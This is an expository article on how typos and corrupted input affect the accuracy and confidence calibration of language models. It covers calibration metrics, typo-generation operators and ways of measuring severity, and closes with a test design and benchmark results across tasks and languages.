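# How typos and corrupted text affect the accuracy and confidence of language models

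## Confidence, calibration and corrupted text: the terms and the question

Large language models are programs that continue a piece of text, and people use them to answer questions, sort documents and extract facts from records. Much of the text given to these models contains errors from typing, scanning or speech recognition. For example, someone in a hurry might type "What is the capital of Australia?" as "Waht is the captial of Austraia?" The last word is one letter away from both "Australia" and "Austria", and a model that reads it as "Austria" will answer Vienna instead of Canberra.

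Suppose that accuracy falls over many such questions. The model's confidence, its estimated chance of being right, may fall too. It might drop from 95% on the clean questions to 75% on the misspelt ones, and software that sends low-confidence answers to a person would then send more of them. But if confidence stays at 95%, the software will let the extra wrong answers through, and nobody who looks only at the confidence can tell that accuracy has fallen.

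Clean input here means the original text. Corrupted input is the same text with errors that change how it is written but not its intended meaning. Severity is how much of the text has changed, usually given as a share of its words or characters.

### Where a confidence comes from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than as individual letters. A component called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and a typo often changes where the splits fall. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete.

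Every token in the finished answer therefore has a probability attached. Token-probability confidence combines them into one number, most often their geometric mean:

$$c = \sqrt[T]{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token, given the question and the tokens before it. Averaging the log probabilities and taking the exponential gives the same number. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) credits the formula to Malinin and Gales. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, which is the reason *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) gives for using it. Ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35, but their geometric mean is still 0.9. A single low-probability token lowers the geometric mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 have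 a geometric mean of 0.6 and an ordinary average of 0.65.

This score measures how well the words of the answer fit what came before them, not whether the answer is true. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which every word follows naturally from the last. Reasoning makes the problem worse. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that the tokens of a final answer can be very likely given a mistaken chain of steps. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", the probability of C as the next token is little evidence of whether C is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they tried to compare token probabilities with other measures.

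Typos can cause the same failure in another way. If the model reads "Austraia" as Austria, "Vienna" becomes a highly probable continuation, even if the user meant Australia. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) propose that models can be highly confident on misspelt questions because they repair the prompt into a coherent problem, possibly the wrong one, and solve that problem consistently.

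Sampling agreement avoids token probabilities altogether. The tester puts the same question to the model $M$ times, with random drawing switched on, and counts how many of the sampled answers $\hat{y}_i$ match the answer $y$ under test:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so if eight out of ten answers are "Canberra", the confidence in that answer is 0.8. This method requires $M$ runs of the model for every question. With free-text answers, somebody also has to decide when two strings amount to the same answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons why confidence is harder to define for language models than for classifiers with a fixed set of labels.

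Stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain. When prompted, the model writes a confidence figure along with its answer, so the method works even if the company behind the model does not release token probabilities. But the figures are coarse. Xiong and colleagues found that models from 2023 mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. In later tests by Michael and colleagues, in which models estimated lifespans, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were still multiples of five, compared with 61% from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

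Asking a model for a confidence score can also change its answer. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a model got 60.4% of questions from unfamiliar domains right when it had to write a score beside its answer, and 65.4% when it only had to answer. So confidence and correctness must be measured on the same answer, a rule that *Same Answer, Different Confidence* sets out. For corrupted text, that means measuring both on the model's answer to the misspelt question, and judging that answer against the intended question.

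### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Hu and colleagues write this condition as $\Pr(C=1 \mid S=t)=t$ for every confidence $t$, where $S$ is the confidence score and $C=1$ means that the answer is correct. A calibrated model can still be wrong often, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low.

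In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two early models of the kind now in general use. They used clean text, some of it similar to the models' training examples and some from other domains. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied noisy text in *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*. They knew of no earlier study of calibration under noise in text classification.

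No finite test can check every value of $t$, so testers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_b)-\text{acc}(B_b)\bigr|$$

$B_b$ is the set of answers in bin $b$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and conf and acc are the mean confidence and the share of correct answers within the bin. The result depends on where the bin edges are. A wide bin can hide calibration errors because overconfident and underconfident answers inside it cancel out.

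ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The overconfidence gap, which is the mean confidence minus the accuracy over the whole set, is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of this gap, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

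$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and a model that reports a confidence of 0.5 on every answer scores 0.25 regardless of how many it gets right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score to expected calibration error (ECE) because a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually assigns to being correct.

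AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In an invented example, a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with confidence 0.9, of which four are right, and five with confidence 0.6, of which two are right. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15. Mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.60, so the overconfidence gap is also 0.15.

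AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. In 12 pairs, the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. Another 10 are ties and count half. In the last 2, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

Now keep the ten answers and change only the confidences attached to them.

| Confidence attached to the answers | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
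|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 for the first five, 0.4 for the others | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Lowering the two values to 0.8 and 0.4 corrects the calibration without changing how the answers are ranked. Giving every answer 0.6 also makes the calibration perfect, but the score is then useless for choosing which answers to check, because all ten have the same score. The Brier score, which depends on both calibration and ranking, is worst for the flat 0.6.

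Something similar happens with real models. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. The ECE was fairly low, at 0.064, but the confidence gave no way to tell wrong answers from right ones. Yadav and colleagues built a detector that tells misspelt questions from clean ones, and used its output as a confidence score. It had the best calibration of any score in their comparison but was close to chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, because knowing that a question contains typos does not tell anyone which answers are wrong.

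### Falling in step

Write the overconfidence gap at severity $s$ as

$$G(s) = \text{conf}(s) - \text{acc}(s)$$

with $s=0$ for clean text. Confidence falls in step with accuracy if $G(s)$ stays at $G(0)$ as $s$ rises. If typos cost a model ten points of accuracy, its mean confidence has to drop by ten points too. The definition does not ask for good calibration at the start: a model that is nine points too sure on clean text and nine points too sure on corrupted text is in step. Nor does it guarantee good ranking, because the average confidence can drop by the right amount while the order of the answers gets worse.

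Yadav and colleagues found a clear calibration failure when they swapped letters in GSM8K problems and gave them to LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model that fills in the tokens of an answer in order of certainty rather than from left to right. Accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, while mean confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 43 points on the original problems and about 61 on the corrupted ones, so the typos account for only about 18 points of it. Someone who tested only the corrupted problems would attribute the whole gap to typos.

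By contrast, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT to sort Twitter messages by emotion, and its ECE rose from 0.020 on clean messages to 0.099 with 10% noise, so most of its miscalibration came with the errors. We need the clean figures to tell these two situations apart.

Even on clean text, the gap between confidence and accuracy varies widely among recent models, and for many it is well above zero. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found a mean stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry before it tried them. Its mean estimate over 87 problems was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering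 50% every time. Still, the AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates gave some information about which problems it would solve. The problems were very hard and the model had itself picked them as promising, so this result is not evidence of a 51-point gap on everyday questions.

Other models err in the opposite direction. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was so overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books that its overall Brier score was 0.367, about twice the score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%. Models with equal accuracy can also differ in confidence. On a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5 both got 97.1% of answers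 right, but their mean stated confidences were 97.9% and 89.3% respectively.

A model that is underconfident on clean text can look well calibrated on corrupted text even if its confidence doesn't respond to the errors. Suppose that typos lowered Fable 5's accuracy on such a quiz to 89% and its confidence did not change. The gap between the two on the corrupted questions would be almost exactly zero. Testers therefore need to measure the gap on clean versions of the same questions too. They cannot count on developers to provide this baseline. Hu and colleagues checked the reports that accompanied major models released after GPT-4 and found no calibration figures in any of them.

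Confidence tends to fall less than accuracy as questions get harder, with or without typos. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect in people, and Michael and colleagues found it in language models. They asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The models stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within twenty years, when the true chance was 92.0%. The true chance differed by 82 points between the two versions, but the stated confidence differed by only 46.

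Typos make questions harder, so we should expect the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy to widen somewhat even if the model has no particular trouble with misspelt text. A wider gap on corrupted questions shows that the model is less well calibrated on them. To show that the spelling is the cause, rather than the difficulty, researchers need to compare the corrupted questions with clean ones that the model answers correctly just as often.

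## Building a graded set of corrupted questions

Testing whether confidence falls as much as accuracy requires two versions of each question that differ only in their errors. The tester has to choose which errors to add and how many, then check that every question still has the same answer. Researchers make these choices so differently that two sets of questions with "10% typos" can differ greatly in difficulty.

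### Choosing the edits

An operator is a rule for making one kind of edit. Here is one question under each of the common operators.

| Operator | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | What is the capital of Australia? |
| Deletion | drops a letter | What is the captal of Australia? |
| Insertion | adds a letter | What is the capiqtal of Australia? |
| Substitution | replaces a letter with any other | What is the capiqal of Australia? |
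| Keyboard neighbour | replaces a letter with one from the next key | What is the capitsl of Australia? |
| Swap | exchanges two adjacent letters | What is the captial of Australia? |
| Look-alike | replaces a letter with a similar shape | What is the cap1tal of Australia? |
| Casing | changes capitals | What is the cAPital of auStralia? |
| Spacing | joins or splits words | What is thecapital of Aust ralia? |

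*perturber* (Tran, 2026) defines 68 operators in 11 families and releases them as a software library. Many are variants of the last three rows. A look-alike can be a digit or a letter from another alphabet. The Cyrillic "а", for example, looks like the Latin "a" on screen but has a different character code, so the tokenizer receives a different word. A test of ordinary typing can leave out Cyrillic letters, because nobody hits one by accident on an English keyboard. Casing operators capitalise every letter, the first letter of each word or a random selection. Spacing operators join words, split them, double the spaces or insert invisible zero-width spaces.

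An operator also needs rules about where the errors go. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors in 12 languages. It picks words with probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a 16-letter word is twice as likely to get a typo as a 4-letter word. It never edits the first letter and favours later ones. A replacement letter comes from the key directly to the left or right of the correct one. A swap must involve letters that a trained typist types with different hands, because such errors happen when the hands are out of sync. MulTypo can turn "capital" into "captial" but not "river" into "rievr", since "v" and "e" are both typed with the left hand.

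You can't always tell from an operator's name what it does. Zhang and colleagues described their letter noise as swapping adjacent characters, but their examples also contain replaced, missing and added letters. "Feeling" becomes "beeling" at the lowest noise level and "beeKipng" at the highest. One reason Tran gives for a shared catalogue is that "typos" can mean different edits in different studies.

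### What "10%" means

The question "Which major river flows through the capital city of Hungary?" has ten words and 60 characters, counting spaces and the question mark. A corrupted version's character error rate is the number of edits needed to restore the original, divided by 60.

| Meaning of "10%" | Corrupted question | Words changed | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of words, one edit each | Which major river flows through the capital city of Hungaty? | 1 of 10 | 1.7% |
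| 10% of characters replaced | Whixh major rivwr flowa through the capitsl citu of Hungaty? | 6 of 10 | 10% |
| Character error rate of 10%, using swaps | Whcih major river flows through the captial city of Hugnary? | 3 of 10 | 10% |

The last version contains only three swaps. The usual edit distance has no operation for a swap, so each one counts as two edits. A variant called Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap as one edit, which gives the same question an error rate of 5%.

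Measuring the damage in tokens gives another figure. Suppose a tokenizer uses one token for each word of the clean question and one for the question mark, 11 in all. If it splits "Hungaty" into two unfamiliar pieces, the first version loses one of the 11 original tokens, or 9%. The second version, with six damaged words, loses six, or 55%.

Published studies also measure the amount of corruption in different ways. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in each selected word, so their rate is the share of words changed. MulTypo multiplies the rate by the number of words to get the number of typos, but one word can receive several. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, used intensities of 4 and 16 edits regardless of text length. Sixteen letter edits would affect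 over a quarter of the characters in the question about Hungary, but under 3% of a 600-character passage. In the 16-word sentence that Zhang and colleagues use as an example, the same six words contain all the errors at 30%, 40% and 50% noise. The added noise damages those words further, eventually turning "able" into "Cbxel".

The effect of errors depends on whether they fall in a few words or in many. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, varied both the share of words with errors and the number of edits in each. Making three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as making one edit in each of 50%. Their explanation is that a reader can still work out a word with one wrong letter, but not a word with three.

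Two tests can also differ in difficulty when they change the same share of characters. With 15.7% of characters changed, replacing letters lowered the models' accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling letters lowered it by 2.4. The share of the clean question's tokens that survived was a better guide to the change in accuracy. Across 18 operators, which included imitations of speech as well as typing errors, the correlation between the two was 0.79, compared with only −0.28 for the share of new tokens.

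However, this measure depends on the tokenizer, so the same text has a different severity for each model. When comparing models, it makes sense to give them all the same text, set the severity by words or characters, and report the surviving tokens for each model.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) treats a noise rate of 0.3 as closest to what users write, and cites a finding that about a quarter of the words in real text messages depart from standard spelling. That rate is probably too high for typos alone, because text messages also contain deliberate spellings such as "u" for "you". The same source cites a count in which about a quarter of the tokens on Twitter were missing from a dictionary, but so were 17% of those in edited English. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) treats MulTypo's highest rate, 0.7, as a stress test rather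 than everyday typing.

### Keeping the answer the same

If a swap changes "48 pens" to "84 pens" in a maths problem, the correct answer changes too, and a model that solves the new problem correctly will still be marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues allowed numbers to be corrupted and looked at GSM8K problems that the models had solved on clean text. When a swap changed a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it changed only other words.

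On GSM8K, swapping characters did more damage than neighbouring-key typos in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, but less in those by Hu, Segura and colleagues, who left the numbers unchanged. The treatment of numbers may explain the disagreement, because swapping two different digits usually produces another plausible number, whereas swapping two letters seldom produces another word.

MulTypo protects digits and number words such as "three" and "hundred". It skips any word that contains a protected string, so a list that included "one" would also protect "phone" and "money". Hu, Segura and colleagues also left the answer options and format instructions clean. In programming tasks, they corrupted the problem description but not the code. If the clean parts were corrupted too, a model could understand the question but still be marked wrong for giving its answer in the wrong form.

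Sometimes the noise destroys information that nobody can recover. "What is the capital of Nigera?" is one deletion away from Niger and one insertion away from Nigeria. If the two countries are equally likely, no reader can be right more than half the time, and the correct confidence is 0.5. In general, the best possible chance of answering a corrupted text $\tilde{x}$ correctly is

$$A_{\max}(\tilde{x}) = \max_a \sum_{x:\,\text{ans}(x)=a} P(x \mid \tilde{x})$$

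where $x$ runs over the clean questions that the writer may have meant and $\text{ans}(x)$ is the answer to each. The sum adds up the probabilities of all the readings that lead to the same answer $a$. A larger model or a better spelling corrector may get closer to this limit but cannot pass it. On such questions the model should lower its confidence, and a tester who demands the original accuracy is asking for the impossible.

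The swapped number is a worse case because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a corrupted numeral is still a valid numeral, so no detector that sees only the corrupted text can find it. Most people who write "84" mean 84, so a model has good reason to be confident, but the test contains only cases where the original number was different. Allowing numbers to be corrupted would therefore make even an ideal reader look overconfident.

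The most direct check is to show people the corrupted question without the original and ask them to write what it was meant to say. In the human test of MulTypo, at least 15 people per language instead judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. In English, they accepted on average 10.0 of the 15 sentences from MulTypo and 4.8 of the 15 from a program that ignored keyboard layout. MulTypo scored higher in all of the 12 languages except Arabic. These ratings are evidence that the typos are realistic, but not that they preserve meaning, since a natural-looking typo can still turn "Austria" into "Australia".

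Tran used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether 313 pairs of texts had the same meaning, and measured the edit distance of each pair to confirm that the text had changed. All the pairs came from only six original texts. The model rated the meaning as the same in all the pairs with changed layout and in 74% of those with word-level noise such as typos. It gave low scores to character edits such as look-alikes, even though, as Tran notes, people can still read the original words, so a model that has trouble reading corrupted text is a poor judge of whether other readers can understand it.

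### How the existing suites differ

Japanese needs its own corruption operators because people type Japanese words in Roman letters, which software called an input method converts into Japanese characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) introduces errors before this conversion. For example, "sanka" should become 参加 ("participation"), but the typo "sanak" becomes 三亜k, which is meaningless. Swapping two letters replaces the whole word, so severity counted in keystrokes is very different from severity counted in characters.

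Another of their operators replaces a word with one that sounds the same, such as 酸化 ("oxidation"), which is also pronounced "sanka". The replacement is a real word with a different meaning, so only the context can show that it is a mistake. Two more operators change Roman letters or digits, for example by writing "AI" in the wide letters used in Japanese typesetting. These operators leave a question unchanged if it has no such characters, so a tester should record how many questions each operator altered.

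| Suite | Errors | Severity | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | one kind of letter noise, three kinds of word noise | five levels | three classification tasks, 4,000 to 7,600 texts per level |
| Zhao and colleagues, MulTypo | keyboard slips in 12 languages | 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 typos per word | six datasets, mostly capped at 1,000 items |
| Tran, perturber | 68 operators | chosen by the user | none; a library for use on any text |
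| Mibayashi and Ohshima | five Japanese input errors | 10% of eligible characters or words | 128 questions from each of three quizzes |
| Hu, Segura and colleagues | six keyboard operators, eleven for speech | 6% to 100% of words, one to three edits each | six benchmarks, up to 200 items from each |

The suite by Zhang and colleagues is the one built to study calibration. Its three tasks are sorting news by topic, sorting Twitter messages by emotion, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Of its four kinds of noise, only the letter noise matches the definition of corrupted input used here. The other three mainly replace words with supposed synonyms. In one example, "sad and sorry for myself" becomes "pitiable and apologise for myself", which probably keeps the emotion but isn't a typo. An average over all four kinds therefore mixes spelling errors with bad paraphrases.

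### Simulated and collected errors

Simulated typos are easy to produce, and the tester knows exactly what changed. Collected errors reflect human habits that a simulator may miss, but they have biases too. WikiTypos, a collection from Wikipedia's edit history, contains only errors that somebody noticed and corrected, and some of its entries replace a word with one of a different meaning. Zhao and colleagues inserted pairs from WikiTypos into their test questions. At a 40% rate, a small Gemma model got 36.2% of school maths problems right with these errors, 42.7% with typos from MulTypo and 26.0% with simulated typos that ignored the keyboard. Ignoring the keyboard can therefore make a model look much more fragile than it would be with human errors, while even a more realistic simulator can make it look somewhat more robust.

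Researchers can also check a simulator against real errors. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five types of simulated Korean error with 729,755 annotated errors from real keyboard and voice input, and the five types cover 96.2% of them. A simulator can cover the types and still get their frequencies or positions wrong. To train *KeySense* (2026), a system for ten-finger typing on touchscreens, its developers aligned what people had typed with what they meant to type, extracted the individual edits and used these real edits to generate new errors. The same method would suit tests of language models on phone typing, which both MulTypo and the keyboard operators of Hu, Segura and colleagues leave out.

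### A design to run

The following design needs only a list of questions, a short program and access to a model.

1. Choose about 700 clean questions with definite answers and at least ten words that are safe to edit. Add a separate set of harder clean questions, to tell the effect of spelling from the effect of difficulty.
2. Protect numbers, number words, answer options, instructions and any name that one typo could turn into another name.
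3. Put the remaining words of each question in a random order. Make one typo in each of the first 10% of them, then extend this to 20% and 40%. Each level then contains all the errors of the level below.
4. Repeat this with five random orders, and record the share of words changed, the character error rate and the surviving tokens for every version.
5. Ask people to restore a sample of the 40% versions without seeing the originals. Analyse the questions that they cannot restore separately, because a drop in confidence is the right response there.
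6. Run the model on every version with the same prompt and settings, and save the answer, its mark and its confidence together. Run the clean questions twice.

The second clean run shows how much the answers vary without any typos. Hu, Segura and colleagues found that 7.5% of answers flipped between right and wrong when they ran the same clean questions twice. They had set the models to always pick the most probable token, but small numerical differences in the computation still changed some answers.

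For question $i$, let $c_{i0}$ be the confidence on the clean version and $y_{i0}$ the mark, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Let $c_{ij}$ and $y_{ij}$ be the same for the $j$-th of $J$ random corruptions at one severity. The change in overconfidence on that question is

$$d_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(c_{ij}-y_{ij}) - (c_{i0}-y_{i0})$$

The average of $d_i$ over all questions estimates $G(s)-G(0)$, the change in the overconfidence gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model on two versions of them:

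$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\text{Var}(d_i)}{\delta^2}$$

With these constants, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size $\delta$ and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. For a 5-point change, $\delta$ is 0.05.

The variance depends mostly on how many answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose that typos lower accuracy by 10 points and mean confidence by 5, so the gap grows by 5 points. Suppose also that the change in confidence has a standard deviation of 15 points and is unrelated to whether the answer changed. With one corruption per question, the formula gives these numbers.

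| Right answers that become wrong | Wrong answers that become right | Var($d_i$) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.11 | about 350 |
| 15% | 5% | 0.21 | about 670 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.31 | about 980 |

The percentages are shares of all the questions. The middle row is a reasonable guess for planning, and a pilot with 100 questions would give a better estimate of the variance. Detecting a 2-point change would take more than six times as many questions. With 128 questions, the size of each Japanese set, such a test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more.

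Using different questions for the clean and corrupted sets would be wasteful. If accuracy were 80% on one and 70% on the other, with the same spread of confidence, each set would need about 1,300 questions.

Corrupting each question five times averages out random differences in which words get the typos, but the five versions don't count as five separate questions because they share the original's difficulty. If half of the variance in the middle row came from which words get the typos, five corruptions per question would reduce the number of questions needed from 670 to about 400. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates standard errors for grouped answers and sample sizes for comparing accuracies. Its sample-size function works with proportions of right answers, so for the overconfidence gap a tester would need to use the variance of $d_i$ instead.

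Expected calibration error and AUROC are not averages over single questions, so the formula does not cover them. For these, the tester can draw questions at random with replacement, keeping all versions of each question together, then recalculate the measure, and repeat the process a thousand times or more. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions this way, and cites a finding by Messing that typical language model evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

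## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

A tester needs to know how far accuracy drops before judging whether confidence drops with it. Researchers have reported accuracy losses from under one point to 38 points when about 10% of the words contain errors. The loss depends on the task, the kind of error and which words the tester leaves unchanged.

### Typing errors compared with filler words

A misspelt word usually uses more tokens than a correct one, so typos make a prompt longer as well as changing its words. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues compared typos with filler such as "um" and "you know", which adds tokens without changing the other words. Their typos were letter swaps and "keyboard noise", their term for neighbouring-key errors.

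They applied each change to 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the words. Four open models of similar size (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B) then answered 1,000 questions from each of four sets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. In PIQA, the model picks the better of two ways to do a practical task, and in HellaSwag it picks which of four endings fits a text. GSM8K contains problems that take several steps of arithmetic and have a numerical answer. The table gives the mean accuracy of the four models with 10% of the words changed.

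| Task | Score from guessing | Clean | Filler | Keyboard noise | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 50% | 85.9% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| PIQA | 50% | 79.7% | 79.0% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 61.6% | 61.8% | 48.0% | 46.7% |
| GSM8K | about 0% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 55.7% | 44.4% |

On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard noise and 56.9% with swaps, but only to 84.0% with filler. Even at the 30% rate, filler lowered accuracy by less than five points for every model on every task. At that rate, mean GSM8K accuracy fell to 19.1% with keyboard noise and 11.2% with swaps. Some of the loss from swaps is an artefact of allowing swaps to change numbers.

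A further test on 500 GSM8K problems confirmed that prompt length is not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Adding filler lengthened the average prompt from 59 tokens to 63, slightly more than the typos did, but Llama-3.1-8B still got 68.6% of the problems right, compared with 69.4% on clean text.

However, the typos themselves did far less damage in this test. Llama lost 5 points to keyboard noise and 1 to swaps, compared with 18 and 28 in the main test at the same typo rate. In two smaller tests of 100 problems each, it lost 16 and 38 points to keyboard noise. Sampling error alone cannot explain this range, so the wording of the prompt or the details of the corruption program probably matter a great deal. Anyone who needs the loss for a particular system would do better to measure it with that system's own prompts.

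### Why models lose more points on maths

An invented math problem might read, "Mia buys four boxes of six pens and gives half of them away. How many pens does she have left?" A model that misreads "half" will get the wrong answer, because the rest of the problem doesn't show how many pens she gave away. By contrast, if a product review says, "The battery died within a week, the screen is scratched and I want my money back," any one of the three complaints is enough to label it negative.

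Suppose a model reads each important word correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. If a problem has $m$ words that it must read correctly, the chance of getting them all is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = q^m$$

If each word survives corruption with probability $q = 0.95$, an answer that depends on five words survives with probability $q^5$, or 77%. A label that needs only two out of three cues survives with probability $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$, or 99%. Writing out the steps adds another risk, because the model continues from text that includes its earlier mistakes.

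Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation with GSM-IC, a version of GSM8K that adds an irrelevant sentence to each problem. Swaps in the part needed for the answer lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while the same amount of damage to the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. So the effect of a typo depends heavily on whether the model needs the damaged word.

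Still, the drop in points exaggerates the difference between maths and multiple choice. A model that understands nothing in PIQA will get half the answers right by guessing, while on GSM8K it will get almost none. A fairer comparison is the share of the accuracy above guessing that the typos remove:

$$L = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}-g}$$

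Here $g$ is the score from guessing. By this measure, keyboard noise in the main test removed 55% of the models' accuracy on PIQA, 37% on HellaSwag, 26% on BoolQ and 19% on GSM8K. Swaps removed 55%, 41%, 20% and 35%, respectively. At the 30% rate, mean accuracy on PIQA was about 50%, no better than guessing.

The number of steps is therefore only part of the explanation. The two options in a PIQA question may differ by only a word or two, so a typo there can remove the one clue that separates them. A BoolQ passage is longer and often contains several clues to the answer.

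### Differences between tasks and languages

Zhao and colleagues used their typo generator, MulTypo, to test 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they did not add typos to numbers. Scores fell most on tasks that require reasoning or generated text, and least on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The Qwen models' average score on XNLI hardly changed at a typo rate of 10%. Their average on MGSM, a translated set of GSM8K problems, fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%. Accuracy also fell on the much harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

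When the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, one small Gemma model's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 38.8% on MGSM and from 55.8% to 43.2% on XNLI. XNLI has three possible labels, so guessing scores about 33%. The model therefore lost more than half of its accuracy above guessing on XNLI, which is supposedly robust to typos.

The next table shows how much of its clean score each family lost at the 10% rate, averaged over tasks. A negative figure means the score rose.

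| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of training text in each language and to the models' familiarity with the Latin alphabet, though Greek doesn't fit the second explanation. The languages were also tested on different sets of tasks (Greek had no maths test, and Bengali had no XNLI), which may account for part of the apparent difference between them. Translation gives a cleaner comparison. The models coped better with typos in English text they were translating into another language than with typos in the other language when translating into English.

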